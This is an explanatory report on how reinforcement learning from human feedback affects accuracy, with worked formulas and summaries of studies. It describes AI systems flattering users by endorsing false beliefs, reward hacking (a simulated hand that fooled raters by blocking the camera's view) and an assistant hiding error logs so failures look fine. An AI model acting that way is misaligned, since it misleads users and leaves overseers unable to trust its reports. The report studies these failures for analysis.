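# Human feedback in reinforcement learning and its effect on accuracy

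## How human feedback trains a reinforcement learning system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. For example, people compare two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind of answer people pick. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were all trained partly this way. The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. Its effect on accuracy is less obvious, because a person can prefer a wrong answer to a right one, and the system that learns from this preference then produces the answers that people judge next. This report examines when that loop makes a system's answers and predictions more accurate, and when it only makes them better liked.

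Reinforcement learning on its own needs no human judges. A program acts, receives a number (the *reward*), and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. In the video game Pong, the reward can be the score, with plus one for a point won and minus one for a point lost. The program starts by moving its paddle at random, and each time it wins a point, the moves it made beforehand become slightly more likely. The system being trained is the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. In Pong, the outputs are paddle movements. A chatbot's policy takes in a prompt and assigns a probability to every response it could write, and the chatbot acts by drawing one response according to those probabilities.

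Most tasks that people want a machine to do have no built-in score like the one in Pong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a formula that is only roughly right often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what people want. A person can judge the result by looking at the egg, but nobody can watch the hundreds or thousands of hours of practice that a policy may need. RLHF therefore adds a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict which outputs people prefer and supplies the reward in their place.

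### The loop

For a chatbot, one round goes like this:

1. The policy writes two or more responses to the same prompt.
2. A *rater*, a person whom the developer asks (and usually pays) to judge outputs for training, marks the better response.
3. The developer trains the reward model to predict such choices. Given a prompt and a response, it returns a single number.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher on the reward model.
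5. Raters judge responses from the adjusted policy, and the round begins again.

Step 5 is expensive, but developers pay for it because old judgements become less useful as the model changes. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that models have different writing habits, so judgements help most when they concern outputs of the model in training or a close relative. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, a vendor charges roughly $500,000 and delivers judgements in weekly batches over about six weeks. Repeated collection matters for accuracy because, after the first round, raters see answers already shaped by earlier raters' choices rather than a neutral sample of what a language model might say.

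### From a choice to a reward

Raters produce choices, and the policy needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to score items from pairwise comparisons. Each response gets a reward $r$, and the chance that raters prefer A to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

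Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a game between them. As with Elo, only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every response's reward would not change any prediction. Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

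Suppose a user asks a chatbot why Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. He did not. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, on its page *Albert Einstein*, gives the citation for his 1921 physics prize, which honours his services to theoretical physics, "especially for his discovery of the law of the photoelectric effect". One response accepts the premise and explains why relativity deserved the prize. The other corrects it. Suppose also (the figure is invented) that 62% of raters prefer the response that agrees with the user. The best-fitting reward gap is then the one whose logistic function equals 0.62:

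$$r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}} = \ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.49$$

So the false answer scores about half a point higher than the true one. The gap would be 1.1 with a 75% majority and 2.2 with a 90% majority. If 62% had preferred the correction instead, the true answer would score 0.49 higher. A real reward model would not match these values exactly, because it has to fit many prompts with one set of parameters.

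The half point leaves out a good deal. It would be the same if every rater leaned slightly towards the agreeing answer, or if 62% were certain of it and the remaining 38%, all physicists, were certain of the opposite. It also doesn't show why anyone chose an answer. Some raters may not have known about the photoelectric effect, while others may have known about it and liked the fuller explanation anyway. Developers usually discard the strength of each preference too. Lambert describes rating forms with five or eight grades, from much better to much worse, whose answers developers commonly reduce to a win or loss before training.

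The agreeing answer is an example of *sycophancy*, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses mathematically how such a bias passes from raters' choices into a policy, and its notation is convenient for the next step.

### How hard training pushes

A policy that did nothing except maximise the reward model's score would soon write things that no rater had ever seen, and there the reward model is guessing. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the original policy. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, with $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

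$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the original one, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. To compute it, we take the new policy's responses, calculate how many times more probable each has become, and average the logarithms of these ratios. If the original policy agreed with the Einstein question half the time and the new one always agrees, with no other change in wording, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the original policy agreed only once in a thousand times, the divergence is about 6.9, because adopting behaviour that was rarer in the original policy adds more to the divergence.

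A large $\beta$ weakens the penalty and lets training move the policy further from its starting point, so $\beta$ measures *optimisation pressure*, which is how strongly training or selection favours high-reward outputs over the policy's original ones. (Many other papers use $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty itself, so a large value there means weaker pressure.) The penalty depends only on distance from the starting point, so it restrains drift towards true answers as much as drift towards false ones. The theory can be used to calculate how far a given reward gap moves the policy.

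A system can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In *best-of-N*, it draws N responses to the same prompt from the original policy, scores each with the reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. N, like $\beta$, controls how strongly the reward model affects the output. With N = 1 the reward model has no effect, and with N = 100 the user sees only the highest-scoring of 100 responses. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so if the two Einstein answers were the only candidates, it would return the higher-scoring one whether the gap was 0.01 or 5. Researchers like the method because it takes little compute and N is easy to vary.

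### From button presses to video clips

In *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) had nine people train a program to play Tetris by sending it positive and negative signals, which served as the reward. The program fitted a model of each trainer's signals and placed every piece where the model predicted the most reward. By the third game, the programs cleared about 66 lines on average. Among programs that learned from the game's own score, the best early result that Knox and Stone found was about 42 lines in the third game, but that program had lost the skill by the fifth and eventually played worse than chance. Other score-trained programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they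 could teach the program to play any better.

In a follow-up, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) found a milder version of the same pattern when nineteen people taught a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. Human reward gave a fast start, but well-tuned learning from the task's own reward reached higher final performance.

TAMER needed a person at the keyboard throughout training, which is practical for a few games of Tetris but not for thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues, a joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind, instead asked people to judge a small sample of the system's behaviour. Raters watched two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell". The system kept practising while raters judged clips and the reward model trained on their choices. The team trained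 several reward models on different random samples of the choices, averaged their scores, and sent raters the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. Selecting pairs this way helped less than one might expect, and it made results worse on some tasks. The team also assumed that raters click at random 10% of the time, even when the right choice is obvious.

Most raters were contractors who had read a sentence or two about each task. They were instructed to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and they took three to five seconds per choice.

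The experiment is useful for judging accuracy because most of its tasks had a true score, which the team hid from the policy and kept for checking. They could also replace the human rater with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, and human choices ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the task. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. On most of them, human feedback did about as well as the program or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the human-trained policy never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback did better than a standard algorithm with access to the true score, because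 the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car, and random play seldom completes the manoeuvre. Each human result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences deserve little weight. Still, human approval can substitute for the true score fairly well when raters can see what matters.

The team then turned to behaviour for which no score existed. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat. This took 900 comparisons, which the researchers judged themselves in less than an hour. Meanwhile, the policy practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, according to OpenAI's blog post on the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, but found the resulting flip much less elegant. That verdict is itself a human preference, but this hardly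 matters for a backflip, since people mostly care how it looks.

In one variant from the same project, the team collected all the human comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless identical rallies. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's post on the project, calls this *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. According to the post, the policy reached situations about which nobody had given feedback, and the reward model overestimated their value.

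The other failure involved a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI reports that the policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, and the evaluators approved because the hand appeared to be grasping it.

These two failures call for different remedies. In Pong, the reward model no longer matched the raters' judgements, and collecting judgements of the newer behaviour would have corrected it. With the hand, the reward model predicted the raters' judgements well enough, but the raters were mistaken. More judgements from the same camera view would have reinforced the trick. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the scene, which helped people estimate depth.

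### Accuracy, approval and whose feedback it is

From here on, *accuracy* means an output's agreement with an answer or outcome established independently of the rater. *Approval* means how favourably a rater or user judges an output, whether or not it is accurate. Raters approved of the hand's behaviour although it was inaccurate. In their first TAMER paper, Knox and Stone deliberately equated the two: "Behavior is correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct." Yet they also reported the number of lines cleared, which can be counted without the trainer's judgement.

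The basic training loop rewards only what raters approve of, and nobody checks a claim against a source unless a rater takes the trouble. Lambert points out that the preferred response in a comparison is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that sometimes every response is wrong. In mathematics and a few other fields, developers can build the comparisons automatically, with a verified answer as the winner and a wrong one as the loser. This makes accuracy part of the reward, but through the checking procedure, without any human preference.

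It also matters who approves. A rater follows written instructions and usually has no stake in the question. The reactions of *users*, the people who use the product, may also become a training signal, through a thumbs-up button or an occasional request to choose between two answers. According to Lambert, some developers train on these reactions directly and others only use them to compare models. He also raises a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the responses, given the danger of sycophancy. In the Einstein case, the user would be judging a correction of their own mistake, while a hired rater would be judging a correction of someone else's.

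Feedback can also enter training without anyone planning it. *Designed* feedback is a signal that developers chose to encourage a particular behavior. *Accidental* feedback is a training signal that they did not intend, or one that rewarded something they did not intend, as might happen if a log of users' clicks got into the training data. These categories can overlap. OpenAI designed the feedback for the robot hand, but it rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the object from the camera's angle.

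The rest of the text covers each kind of evidence in turn: theory, studies of raters, training experiments, products that learn from their users, and incident reports. Their findings can disagree without any of them being wrong. Theorists usually assume that training finds the best policy for a given reward, but real training only approximates it. Studies of raters typically measure their judgement on a fixed set of answers, whereas training keeps shifting the policy towards answers that raters approve, including those they approve by mistake. People might judge 70% of a fixed set correctly and do much worse on the answers of a policy trained on their judgements. Training experiments capture this shift, but mostly use questions with known answers so that researchers can measure accuracy. Deployed products provide reactions from real users, but the right answer is often unknown and the company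 decides which figures to publish. Incident reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can show how a failure happened but not how often such failures occur.

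## Theory: when rewarding human judgement produces accuracy

Suppose that training works perfectly and finds the policy with the best balance between reward and distance from the original policy. That policy has a known form, which Shapira and colleagues take as their starting point:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Training multiplies the original probability of each response by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one. A response with a higher reward gets a larger weight, and a larger $\beta$ widens the differences between weights. A response with zero probability under the original policy stays at zero, however high its reward.

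It follows that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it carry more weight than average. Let $g$ be 1 for a response that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that does not. Then the change in the rate of agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

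The covariance, Cov, is positive if agreeing responses tend to have larger weights than the others, and negative if they tend to have smaller ones. The formula has no term for truth, and the same rule would hold if $g$ marked true responses, short ones, or those that open with a compliment.

### How far half a point moves the policy

In the Einstein example, the answer that accepts the user's false premise earned about half a point more reward than the correction. If, for simplicity, all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all corrections earn the same lower reward, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta \times \text{gap}}$. A policy that originally agrees 40% of the time has odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. With $\beta = 1$ and a gap of 0.5, the odds become 0.67 × 1.65 = 1.10, so the trained policy agrees about 52% of the time.

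| Original rate of agreement | Answer that earns 0.5 more | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Agreement | 52% | 75% |
| 40% | Correction | 29% | 13% |
| 2% | Agreement | 3.3% | 8.4% |

The first two rows differ only in which answer raters preferred, and training amplifies either preference. The last row shows that the effect also depends heavily on the original policy. If that policy agrees with a share $p$ of users, the formula for the change contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at 40% but only 0.02 at 2%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, is largely unaffected. Strong enough training still overcomes this protection, and at $\beta = 8$ the policy that began at 2% would agree 53% of the time.

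Best-of-N, which ignores the size of the gap, has a worse effect in this example because the system returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N drafts agrees. If the policy agrees 40% of the time, the system would return an agreeing answer 64% of the time with two drafts and 87% with four. If the policy agrees 2% of the time, the rate would be 18% with ten drafts and 87% with a hundred.

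### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

Real answers differ in more than whether they agree, so agreeing answers have a range of rewards and corrections have another. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap between the two averages back to the raters. They look at *mixed pairs*, in which one response agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they take the probability $P$ that raters choose the agreeing response and convert it to log-odds. The average over all mixed pairs that the original policy would produce is their *mixed-pair bias statistic*:

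$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

When the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, $B$ equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of corrections. If $B$ is positive, light training makes the policy agree more.

One might expect $B$ to be positive whenever raters usually choose agreement. But log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1, so a few crushing defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers are fluent and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth rambles and wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, yet

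$$B = 0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.09$$

Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority short of unanimity.

A negative $B$ shows only that light training reduces agreement. Heavier training can increase it, because the effect then depends on the highest-scoring answers rather than on average scores. In the rambling example, agreement falls while $\beta$ is below about 0.1. Above that, the fluent agreeing answers gain more probability than the rambling ones lose, and agreement rises. Conversely, if a few corrections earn very high rewards, heavy training favours correction even when the average correction scores poorly.

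Raters' choices may also be inconsistent with any set of rewards, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which $B$ is +0.32 but the fitted reward model favours correction by 0.07. They show that a positive $B$ still guarantees that the reward model favours agreement if $B$ is large enough compared with the model's average error on mixed pairs.

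### What real reward models favour

To see how often such gaps occur, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from standard tests such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They took the questions from an existing collection of sycophancy tests, which adds pressure from the user to each one. In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer ("but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges an answer the chatbot has already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. The team then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

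Answers that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher on average than corrections for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was similar for three reward models with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Where agreement scored higher, these reward models would have trained a policy to repeat the mistake.

The researchers then split the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N to the answers of a different language model. A larger N produced more agreement on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less on those where correction had. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and to select answers, so the test mainly confirms that a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. They also found that a model agreed with users' mistakes more often after reinforcement learning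 than before.

Style may account for part of the gap. An answer written to support the user is probably warmer and less hedged than one written to correct them, and the team did not control for length or tone. They also used small, public reward models, whereas companies often use larger, private ones. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and an exact solution, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training could alter the predicted effects.

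### A penalty on agreement

If agreement earns half a point too much, the obvious remedy is to take half a point away. In the Einstein example, subtracting 0.5 from every agreeing answer closes the gap, and the policy agrees 40% of the time at any $\beta$, as it did before training. When rewards vary within each group, the required penalty is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

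where $m_1$ is the average weight $e^{\beta r}$ of the agreeing answers and $m_0$ that of the corrections. If corrections already carry more weight, the penalty is zero and training goes on reducing agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the original did, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the ordinary RLHF result. In that sense it gives up as little as possible of whatever else the raters taught.

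The penalty stops training from making the policy less accurate, but it does not make the policy more accurate than it was at the start, and 40% is still a high rate of agreement with a falsehood. The penalty should also apply only when the user is wrong, because penalising agreement with a user who correctly credits the photoelectric effect would teach the policy to contradict a true statement. A developer therefore needs to know which prompts contain a false belief and needs a program that detects agreement, including agreement conveyed only by omission. A policy trained against such a detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their penalty. They cite earlier work in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward, but nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty preserves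 the other benefits of training better than a cruder one would.

### Do people reward agreement more when the prompt is their own?

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater who doesn't share the user's belief may still find the agreeing answer kinder to the user. This would fit Sharma and colleagues' (2024) finding that people favour answers matching a user's beliefs even after accounting for truthfulness. Or the rater may share the user's misconception and choose the answer that sounds right.

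If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when people judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves. The person who asked the Einstein question already holds the mistaken belief, but a stranger holds it only if the mistake is common. Independent raters would therefore help most with uncommon errors. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on prompt writers' own judgements produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than training on independent raters' judgements. They have not tested this, but one could do so by showing the same responses to each prompt's writer and to a stranger and comparing their choices.

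### When the policy outruns the reward model

So far, we have assumed that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences on every possible response. A real reward model learns from a limited sample, and training can fail when it reaches behaviour outside that sample, as it did with the Pong policy that stopped trying to score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this failure develops as the policy is optimised harder against the reward model.

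The team needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of this "gold" model's choices. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against a smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold one. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

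Two formulas fitted the gold score. Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that the team estimated separately for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constant $a$ reflects how quickly the score improves at first, and $b$ how quickly further optimisation reduces that improvement. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Their data also suggest that divergence is a poor way to compare methods, since reinforcement learning reached a much higher divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement.

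Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose its score is the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for lucky errors, and the fraction of the apparent improvement that is real equals

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half the apparent improvement is real, so the gold score still rises, but more slowly than it seems to. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the gold score mostly to responses unlike those in the training sample. For example, if longer answers were always better in the sample, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

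More comparisons and larger reward models gave better results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In these experiments, the usual penalty on divergence had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy. Collecting fresh judgements during training should help more. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $b\,d \ln k$ to the final score if the constants stay the same from round to round, but they did not test this.

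A newer study quantifies the value of extra judgements. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a ceiling on the achievable improvement that grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\ln M$, more optimisation cannot help without more data. More data helps slowly, too. By this formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about 11%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater, the best gold score followed the predicted curve closely as $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models.

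Overoptimization also occurs in methods that adjust the policy directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula describes these methods as well. They used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

All three studies used a model as the standard of quality, so their curves show how simulated approval falls but don't measure accuracy. If the gold model scored the false answer about Einstein higher, a perfect copy would too, and their agreement would appear as success on the curves. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out another source of error, in which raters choose answers that only appear to give them what they want, and use the robot hand as an example.

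### When raters see only part of what happened

The robot hand fooled people because they saw it from only one angle. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general problem. In its model, the rater chooses by the same rule as before but sees only an observation, such as a camera image or a log file. The rater forms a belief about what might have produced the observation and judges the average value of those possibilities. Training therefore maximises how good the outcome looks to the rater, which can differ from how good it is.

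One of their examples is an assistant that installs software called CUDA and can add a command that hides error messages. The rater reads the log afterwards. Suppose (the values are invented) that a working installation is worth 6 to the user, no attempt 0, a failure with a visible error −2, and a hidden failure −4, because nobody will know to fix it. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success always shows up in the log. An assistant that leaves errors visible is worth

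$$0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 2$$

on average, and one that hides them is worth 1. But when the log is silent about CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant never tried and only a 10% chance that it hid a failure. Silence then looks worth −0.4, and the assistant that hides errors appears to be worth

$$0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-0.4) = 2.8$$

Training selects the worse of the two. A more suspicious rater, who put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%, would remove the incentive.

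Too much suspicion also causes problems. In another example, a successful installation produces no message by default, and the rater suspects that the assistant skipped the job. Training can then favour a long, detailed log, which the rater would rather not read, because it proves that the assistant did the work.

Lang and colleagues prove that one of these two problems must arise whenever training on partial observations leads to a policy that is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best to the rater. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation.) It rests on a simple identity. For any policy,

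$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

where the terms on the right are the average amounts by which the rater judges outcomes too favourably or too harshly. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. Lang and colleagues call the first result *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, because the policy pays a real price to make a good impression. Neither requires any intention to mislead.

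The identity can be applied to factual answers by giving true answers the value 1 and false ones 0, and assuming that raters accept or reject every answer outright. Overestimation is then the share of the policy's answers that are false but accepted, and underestimation is the share that are true but rejected. A policy can gain approval by writing more falsehoods that raters miss. It can also gain approval by keeping to truths that are easy to confirm, even if it then answers fewer questions correctly.

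If developers knew what raters believe when they see each observation, they could correct for those beliefs when training the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters on four versions of the software examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The corrected method found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. The correction can't recover some information. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the user minds the difference. The method also needs a precise account of the rater's beliefs, which is very hard to write down for a person, though easy for a simulated rater.

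### Conditions for accuracy

Training on human feedback can make answers to a question more accurate only if the original policy sometimes writes a true answer, since training can only reweight what the policy already produces. Raters must also have enough information to tell the true answer from the false one, and must prefer the true one when they can tell. The reward model must keep matching raters' choices as training shifts the policy's responses, which requires either limiting how far the policy is optimised against the reward model or collecting new judgements.

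Training can improve accuracy even when the raters are unreliable. If 62% of them choose the true answer and the policy starts out right 60% of the time, it will be right 71% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 87% at $\beta = 3$, more often than the raters in both cases. Random carelessness only shrinks the reward gap between true and false answers. If the raters share a misconception, however, the false answer can earn the higher reward, and training then amplifies the mistake just as effectively.

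Errors of this sort do not cancel out across questions. Suppose the true answer earns 0.5 more on 65% of questions and the false answer earns 0.5 more on the other 35%, about the split that Shapira and colleagues measured. For two policies that start out equally accurate on every question, overall accuracy would change as follows:

| β | Policy that starts at 60% | Policy that starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
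| 0 | 60% | 80% |
| 1 | 63% | 81% |
| 3 | 65% | 78% |
| 6 | 65% | 70% |

Both policies end up near 65% accuracy, the share of questions on which the true answer gets the higher reward. The feedback improves the weaker policy, but beyond a $\beta$ of about 1 it makes the better one worse. A developer who watched only the average reward would not notice this, because the average reward rises with every increase in $\beta$.

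## How accurate the people giving feedback are

In the last example, the true answer earned the higher reward on 65% of questions. In practice, that share depends on how well people judge answers. Researchers can study this without training a policy by showing people answers whose accuracy has been separately checked and counting their mistakes. The mistakes that many raters share matter most, because training amplifies them.

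### Agreement among raters

Developers often have no answer key, so they check whether raters agree with one another. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to look for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, which were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly by language models. For a random subset, they collected extra judgements and computed Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. On a yes-or-no question,

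$$\text{AC1} = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}, \qquad C = 2q(1-q)$$

where $A$ is how often two raters give the same verdict and $q$ is the share of "yes" verdicts. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The crowdworkers reached 0.94 on whether a text refused the request, which anyone can see at a glance. On whether it contained a factual error they reached 0.64, the lowest of the ten.

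Hosking and colleagues call even 0.64 good agreement. But how accurate are raters who agree that often? If they flag one text in five (an invented figure), an AC1 of 0.64 means that two raters match about 76% of the time. When they differ, exactly one of them is right. When they match, they are both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy therefore lies somewhere between

$$\frac{1-A}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1+A}{2}$$

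or between 12% and 88%. Low agreement rules out high accuracy, but high agreement hardly rules out anything. Raters who all believe that Einstein won his Nobel Prize for relativity would agree perfectly.

Assuming that raters make their mistakes independently narrows the range. An agreement of 76% then implies that each rater is right about 86% of the time, and a majority vote among several raters would be right more often. But raters who share a misconception, or who respond to the same tone, make mistakes on the same texts, so their mistakes are not independent.

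### Confident wording hides errors

Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of crowdworkers score the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, by whatever standard they liked, and then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing the request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misstating the material in the prompt lowered it much less. Some of this difference may be an artefact, since the labels for factual errors were the least reliable of the ten, and unreliable labels make an effect look smaller than it is.

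A second experiment tested whether raters notice factual errors. The researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure, and crowdworkers marked the errors in the models' responses. For comparison, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text sounded assertive.

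The raters marked more factual errors in the cautious texts than in texts written without any instruction about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. This comparison leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, and they had a hypothesis to confirm. Still, a rater who trusts confident wording could easily prefer a confident but false claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity to a hesitant correction.

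Asking raters about facts separately from quality doesn't fully solve the problem, because their overall impression of a text also affects how they judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below the text it was paired with more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors in it, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a text less accurate.

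Assertive texts also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that assertiveness impresses raters or that good answers tend to be more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, gave answers that sounded more assertive than other models' answers with the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness, and it is only preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

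### Rewards that are not judgements

The crowdworkers were trying to judge the texts, but people who train a learning agent live often use the reward for something else. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people teaching a simulated robot rewarded it for past actions but also in advance, to steer what it did next. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal report the same habit in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning*, and add that people changed how they gave rewards as they formed an idea of how the robot learned.

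An ordinary reinforcement learning program credits a reward to what has just happened. If a robot is standing next to a bowl and the teacher presses the reward button to urge it to pick the bowl up, the program learns that standing next to bowls is good. The teacher is not mistaken about the task, so a more expert teacher would not help. Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot so that people could guide it as well as reward it, and it learned significantly better on several measures with a second group of users. Teachers also press the reward button to encourage the learner, but they do this less when they have a separate button for encouragement.

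One advantage of comparisons is that people have little room to give encouragement when they choose the better of two video clips. A thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer is closer to the robot's reward button, since one user may press it because the answer is correct and another to say thanks.

### Users who judge advice about themselves

Users also have a personal stake that hired raters lack. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people ask a chatbot about their own behaviour. They first found that 11 language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

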